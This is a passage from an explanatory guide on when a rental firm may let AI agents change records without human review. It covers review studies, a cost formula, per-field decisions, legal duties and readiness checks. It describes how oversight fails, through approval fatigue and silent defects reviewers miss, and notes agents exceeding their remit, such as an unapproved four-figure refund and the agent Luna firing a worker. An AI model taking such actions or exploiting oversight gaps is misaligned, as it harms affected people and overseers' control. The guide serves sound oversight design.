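To verify the repair, a person compares the 320 corrected discounts with the signed contracts. One comparison covers all three invoices for a customer, as long as the terms didn't change between invoices. The bank statement should show 320 refunds totaling €23,760, with no payment reference appearing twice. The firm should also check a sample of the other 3,680 contracts, since the lineage records may be incomplete.

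The last step is to add the missing check, which compares every invoice with the confirmed contract terms before the firm sends it. The firm can test the check by reintroducing the original error in a copy of the system.

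## Deciding whether a system may run without human review

By this stage, the rental firm has checks on its records, on changes to its software and on the checks themselves. It still has to decide whether a person should read each of the agents' 2,000 monthly changes before it takes effect. At five minutes per change, that would take about 167 hours a month, roughly a full-time job.

### The case against reading every change

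Robert C. Martin wrote *Clean Code*, a well-known book on writing programs that other people can understand. In a July 2026 post quoted in *Releasing AI-generated software* (Seemann, 2026), he announced that he no longer read the code his agents wrote, because reading it would mean losing the productivity they offered. He had placed the agents under what he called extreme constraints, including several kinds of test and mutation testing, and had "very high confidence" in code that passed them all.

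Martin still read some of what the agents produced. In August he had an agent audit each finished task, and he advised others to read such audits very carefully, especially the parts about work that the agent had not done. Goldsmith (2026), in *Uncle Bob Stopped Reading the Code*, adds that Martin estimated he was working at five times his old speed overall. The agents were ten to twenty times as fast as he was on small tasks, but the checks took up much of the time saved.

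In September Martin still chose not to read the code, but he wrote that the agents had improved so much that he no longer needed his harness, meaning the tests and rules he had built around them (quoted in Fowler, 2026, *Fragments*). This is a much weaker argument for an operator to rely on than his July one, because it rests on confidence in the agents rather than in the tests. Fowler also complains that Martin's posts contain little detail. Strict tests still seem necessary, because in the benchmark on growing programs, GPT 6 Astra failed a test for an earlier requirement at about half of the checkpoints where it met the newest one.

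Seemann, a programmer who was skeptical of agents testing each other's work, makes the more careful case. He first reacted to Martin's post by asking how anyone could know that unread code was correct, then reflected that reading code had never settled that question. Reviewers overlook defects, and a developer who writes tests first may not notice that one is missing. As with self-driving cars, he argues, a process run by AI only has to be better than the one run by people. He sees no inherent barrier to this, though he doesn't claim it has happened yet.

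Code review also does less to find defects than many people assume. Osmani (2026), in *The Code Nobody Reads*, cites a 2013 Microsoft study in which only 14% of 570 review comments concerned defects. Others dealt with matters such as teaching, shared context and better approaches. The study doesn't show what share of defects reviewers caught, since there may have been few to find. Osmani, who helps build a coding tool, also cites an Anthropic analysis of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, which found that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of them before release. He thinks most had slipped past careful people because faulty code often looks fine when a reviewer sees only the lines that changed.

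### The case for a person who knows the purpose

Tests can only enforce what someone has thought to write down. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, describe a program P that passes an evaluator E, given the requirements R and a model M of the conditions in which the program will run:

E(P, R, M) = pass

The business needs the system to do what people intend under real conditions. Krentsel and colleagues call the difference between what people intend and what someone has written down the requirement gap. The model gap is the difference between the assumed conditions and the real ones. Even a formal proof that the system meets its written requirements under the assumed conditions does not close either gap.

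At the rental firm, the agent's task was to "store rates consistently". Nobody added that customers' prices must stay the same, probably because it seemed too obvious. More AI reviewers might not have noticed the omission, because they would have worked from the same instructions.

Better requirements help, but Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can show that a list of them is complete for a system in a changing world. People often find it easier to judge a particular case than to state the general rule. For example, a manager may not realize that large refunds need approval until an agent has paid a four-figure one.

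*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on errors that only someone familiar with a field's conventions would recognize. One of the five functions calculated part-year insurance premiums with a fixed 365-day year instead of the actual number of days. The share of reviews that found a function's error ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how obscure the convention was. In one experiment, all five reviews of a function that estimated interest rates between known values raised a concern about sorting but declared the faulty calculation correct.

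These results support the claim that only someone with the right knowledge can see some errors, although five functions are too few to estimate how common such errors are. They don't show that this person has to read every change. An insurance expert can state the day-counting rule once, and a program can then check after every change that the code still follows it.

Accountability is another reason to involve humans. Stanford Law School's article on StrongDM, whose rules forbid human code review, points out that the law assumes someone looked at the work. If an unread module fails, it is unclear whether the engineers who designed the process, the AI provider or the seller is liable. A customer who asks how the software was built may get a truthful answer but still be unable to judge whether the process was good enough. The most serious risk the article describes is that after years without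 reading code, nobody will know why the software failed or how to fix it.

Seemann agrees that responsibility will fall on people, because a court can't imprison a language model but can punish whoever signed off on the release. Osmani's *Own the Outer Loop* (2026) sets a useful standard for that person, who should be able to explain what changed, why it was safe and what will happen if that judgment is wrong.

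Someone can meet this standard without reading everything. A finance director already signs accounts containing thousands of entries they have never seen. Krentsel and colleagues also say people can delegate routine decisions and still keep authority over important ones. The two camps therefore disagree more about how much the responsible person gains from reading each change than about whether a person should be responsible.

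### What reviewers miss

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a controlled study of 36 people who completed programming tasks with an agent. The agent's work was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes had a silent defect. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and some saw that evidence but misinterpreted it.

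Better displays don't necessarily solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people who read an agent's step-by-step log missed small errors that had large effects. With a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. A firm's reviewers would probably say that such a display helped, even if their accuracy had not improved.

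Heavy volume seems to make reviewers less attentive. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects on GitHub and found that someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with signs of AI use, and it fell below 30% for accounts that submitted changes in very large numbers. People also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines. By June 2026, the rate was 36% of the early 2024 rate for all changes on AI-assisted changes, and 46% on other changes. This drop is only indirect evidence of declining attention, because better or wordier code could explain part of it.

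People also start approving requests without scrutiny after seeing enough harmless ones. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and Perplexity identify this approval fatigue as a core weakness of systems that ask a person to confirm each action. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that reviewers may eventually lose the skills they need, and that this can happen long before any visible failure.

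People are better at catching silent failures when they read a system's output and know what it is for. Wu found most of the silent failures in his personal assistant this way, because he read its summaries and knew their purpose. The rental firm's discount change would look harmless to someone reading only the edit, because the fault was in a program that the edit didn't touch. Someone with the signed contract and the €249.75 invoice could catch the error by comparing two numbers.

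None of these studies compares human reviewers with a strong set of automatic checks on real business records. They give good reason to doubt that having people read every change is a reliable safeguard, but they don't prove that removing human review is safe.

A firm can test its reviewers by planting errors among the changes they read, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests. If reviewers miss more planted errors in the afternoon or after a busy week, the firm has given them too much to read. The paper also recommends moving people between tasks and having them do some work without AI, which helps them keep the skills they need for review.

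### Reviewing changes, samples, outputs or rules

"Human review" can mean several kinds of work, and a firm that drops one can keep the others.

| What a person reviews | Time at the rental firm | Would it expose the discount error? |
|---|---|---|
| Every change before it takes effect | 167 hours a month | Only if the reader thinks of the billing program |
| A random sample of invoices, compared with signed contracts | Under 2 hours a month | Very probably |
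| Outputs, such as a list of invoices that changed unexpectedly | Minutes for each group of differences | Yes, if the list shows 320 invoices rising by €24.75 |
| Rules, such as what an invoice must match | A few hours at first, then whenever a rule changes | Yes, if the reviewer requires invoices to match contracts |

Reviewing rules makes the best use of someone who knows the business, because a program applies each of their decisions to every later invoice. It also has the most serious weakness, because the program can't catch errors that nobody thought to write a rule for. Reviewing samples and outputs helps to fill that gap by showing a person real results, including cases that no rule covers. The firm should therefore stop reading individual changes only if it keeps reviewing rules, samples and outputs.

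### Five questions for each type of record

Osmani argues that how soon a team can stop reading code depends on two costs, that of checking work nobody has read and that of undoing a failure the checks miss. Both vary between records in the same system, so one decision for the whole business would be too strict for some records and too lax for others. The rental firm can ask five questions about each type:

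1. Can the firm reverse an error, including its effects on people outside the firm?
2. Is there outside evidence, which agents can't alter, that a program can compare the record with?
3. Would the firm find an error while it can still be reversed?
4. What would an error cost, compared with the cost of review?
5. Who would be harmed, and could they notice and object?

If an action can't be undone, a person should approve it, or the firm should redesign it so that it can be. If there is no outside evidence to check the results against, automatic checks can test only whether the records agree with each other, so a person has to look at more of the results. The time it takes to find an error also matters, because the means of undoing it, such as a clean backup, can expire before anyone notices the error.

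The fourth question allows a rough calculation. Let c be the cost of reviewing one change, p the chance that it still contains a silent error after the automatic checks, s the share of such errors that a reviewer catches, and L the average loss from one. Reviewing every change is worth the money if:

p × s × L > c

Suppose two of the rental firm's 2,000 monthly changes contain an error that gets past the checks, so p is 0.001. Reviewers catch half of these errors, and the five minutes they spend on each change cost €3.33. Review then pays for itself only if the average error costs more than about €6,700. Most errors, such as a misspelled street name, cost far less.

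Changes to price fields, unlike routine edits, are worth reviewing. If one in a hundred contains such an error and the loss is €23,760, as it was for three months of the discount error, each review saves an average of about €119, which justifies the review even if it takes an hour and costs €40. The firm should therefore have someone who knows the billing process examine every change to a price field, its unit or the code that uses it, and let routine edits through without review.

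The value of s has to be measured with planted errors, because a reviewer's confidence is a poor guide. Agents' accuracy alone doesn't determine how much human review a system needs either. Wang and colleagues' study of errors in 95 failed agent runs cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

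For the rental firm, the answers might look like this:

| Question | Product description | Invoice | Payroll entry | Permanent deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible? | Usually, by editing the page | Mostly, with a credit note and refund | Partly, since overpayments are hard to recover | Only from a backup |
| Outside evidence? | The manufacturer's data sheet | The signed contract | The employment contract and signed timesheet | Often none after the deletion |
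| Time to find an error without a prior check | Weeks | Months | Days for missing pay, months for wrong tax | Until someone needs the record |
| Possible cost | A few euros, or an injury if a safety limit is wrong | €24.75 per discounted invoice | A worker's rent money | The whole record |
| Who is harmed? | The customer or machine operator | The customer | The employee | Anyone who relied on the record |
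| Decision | No review of wording, automatic comparison of safety limits | No review of each invoice, but a check against the contract before sending | A person approves the payroll | A person approves it after a waiting period |

It is safer to decide whether agents may work without human review for each field than for the whole page. Even a routine product description may include the maximum load of a lifting platform. An error in that number could injure someone, and correcting the page later would not undo the injury. The firm can let agents write the text freely and have a program copy the load limit from the confirmed data sheet.

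For invoices, the automatic comparison has to be able to stop the billing run. If it just sends a warning while the invoices go out, the firm's only protection is its ability to issue refunds. Seemann counts a wrongly applied discount as a benign error because the seller can compensate the customer. That is reasonable for a single online order, but compensating 320 customers who have overpaid for months takes a lot of work.

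Payroll has fewer records, but an error does more serious harm to each person affected. If the rental firm has 25 employees, a person could compare everyone's pay with the contracts and timesheets in 75 minutes, at three minutes each. A firm that size has little reason to drop human approval. A company with 10,000 employees would need to automate the comparison, and people could concentrate on new employees, changed pay rates and changed bank accounts. Employees are likely to notice missing wages, but may not notice an error in their pension contributions for years.

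The firm can make deletions reversible by having the agent hide records while the data stays in storage that the agent can't erase. After a waiting period, a person approves a list of records for permanent deletion. The period should be longer than the firm usually takes to find a wrong deletion, though privacy law may limit how long it can keep personal data.

Some cases will fall outside the firm's plans. Krentsel and colleagues suggest that an agent that has handled thousands of refunds below $100 should ask before paying its first four-figure refund. If nobody is available, they would limit the agent to actions it can reverse. The rental firm could apply the same rule to its first foreign-currency invoice.

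### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. A firm must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. People can demand a correction, and the firm must pass it on to anyone who received the wrong data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A firm that can't trace where an error went will find it hard to meet that duty.

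The GDPR's accuracy rule doesn't require a person to read every change. A separate provision restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, with exceptions such as explicit consent. The GDPR protects the data of living people, so it covers the rental firm's payroll and the details of its customers' contact persons, but generally not the price on a company's invoice.

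In the US, public companies must maintain internal control over financial reporting, meaning procedures that give reasonable assurance that their accounts are reliable. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires management to assess these controls every year, and at larger companies an outside auditor must also give an opinion. If there is a reasonable possibility that the controls won't prevent or detect a material misstatement in time, the company has a material weakness, and management can't describe the controls as effective.

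Automatic controls can satisfy these rules, but management needs evidence that they worked and that nobody changed them without permission. A small error in revenue can also be a much larger error in profit. The discount error adds 0.8% to the rental firm's revenue, but if the firm normally earns a profit of 10% of revenue, it adds about 8% to the reported profit.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and the organizations that use these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Systems that evaluate job applicants, decide on dismissals or assess people's creditworthiness generally count as high-risk, but ordinary billing systems are unlikely to. An agent like Luna, which fired a shop worker in San Francisco, would probably be covered if it worked in the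 EU. The Act also requires that people with the necessary competence and authority oversee high-risk systems.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. A firm with a high-risk system should confirm the date in the current regulation before relying on the extra time. Six months is also short for a firm worried about silent drift, because an error may go unnoticed for longer.

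### Owners and readiness checks

Even a sound decision to drop review can go out of date. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) describes an agent that staff had built in the legal department of a large aerospace company. When someone asked how the company would detect that the agent had stopped working correctly, and who would be alerted, nobody could answer.

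Levy and Berger propose what they call continuous assurance, in which programs regularly collect evidence that an agent is still fit for use. The process starts with a map of everything the agent depends on, such as its model, tools, data sources, permissions and schedule. A readiness contract then lists the conditions that must hold before anyone relies on the agent. For the rental firm's billing run, it might require that:

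- the confirmed terms of all 4,000 contracts are available to the checking program;
- the billing program produces the right amounts for a set of test contracts;
- the last scheduled run took place and reported the expected number of invoices;
- the agents' model, tools and permissions are the same as when the firm last tested the checks;
- a named owner and a deputy still work there, and a test alarm has reached one of them.

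The firm should run these checks before each billing run and after any relevant change. The owner needs the authority to stop the invoices, because someone who only receives alarms can't take responsibility for the result. For a minor agent, a failed check may lead only to a message to the agent's owner. For agents in important workflows, Levy and Berger propose alerting an administrator and possibly restricting the agent until it passes again.

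Levy and Berger also distinguish a confirmed fault from something nobody can verify. If the AI provider doesn't reveal whether it has changed a model, the firm should record the answer as "unknown", not as a pass. In a small trial, an AI auditor handled all six test scenarios as expected, including one with a missing data source and one with no valid owner. However, they wrote the scenarios and expected findings themselves, and did not measure how many faults the auditor would miss in practice. The auditor also depends on a model, so it can degrade like the agents it checks.

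A readiness check can show that the billing run has what it needs, but not that every invoice is right. To check the invoices, the firm still has to compare them with the signed contracts. It should also write down in advance which events would bring back human approval, such as a planted error getting past the checks, a new model or the owner's departure. A person would then approve each billing run before the invoices go out, until the firm has dealt with the cause.
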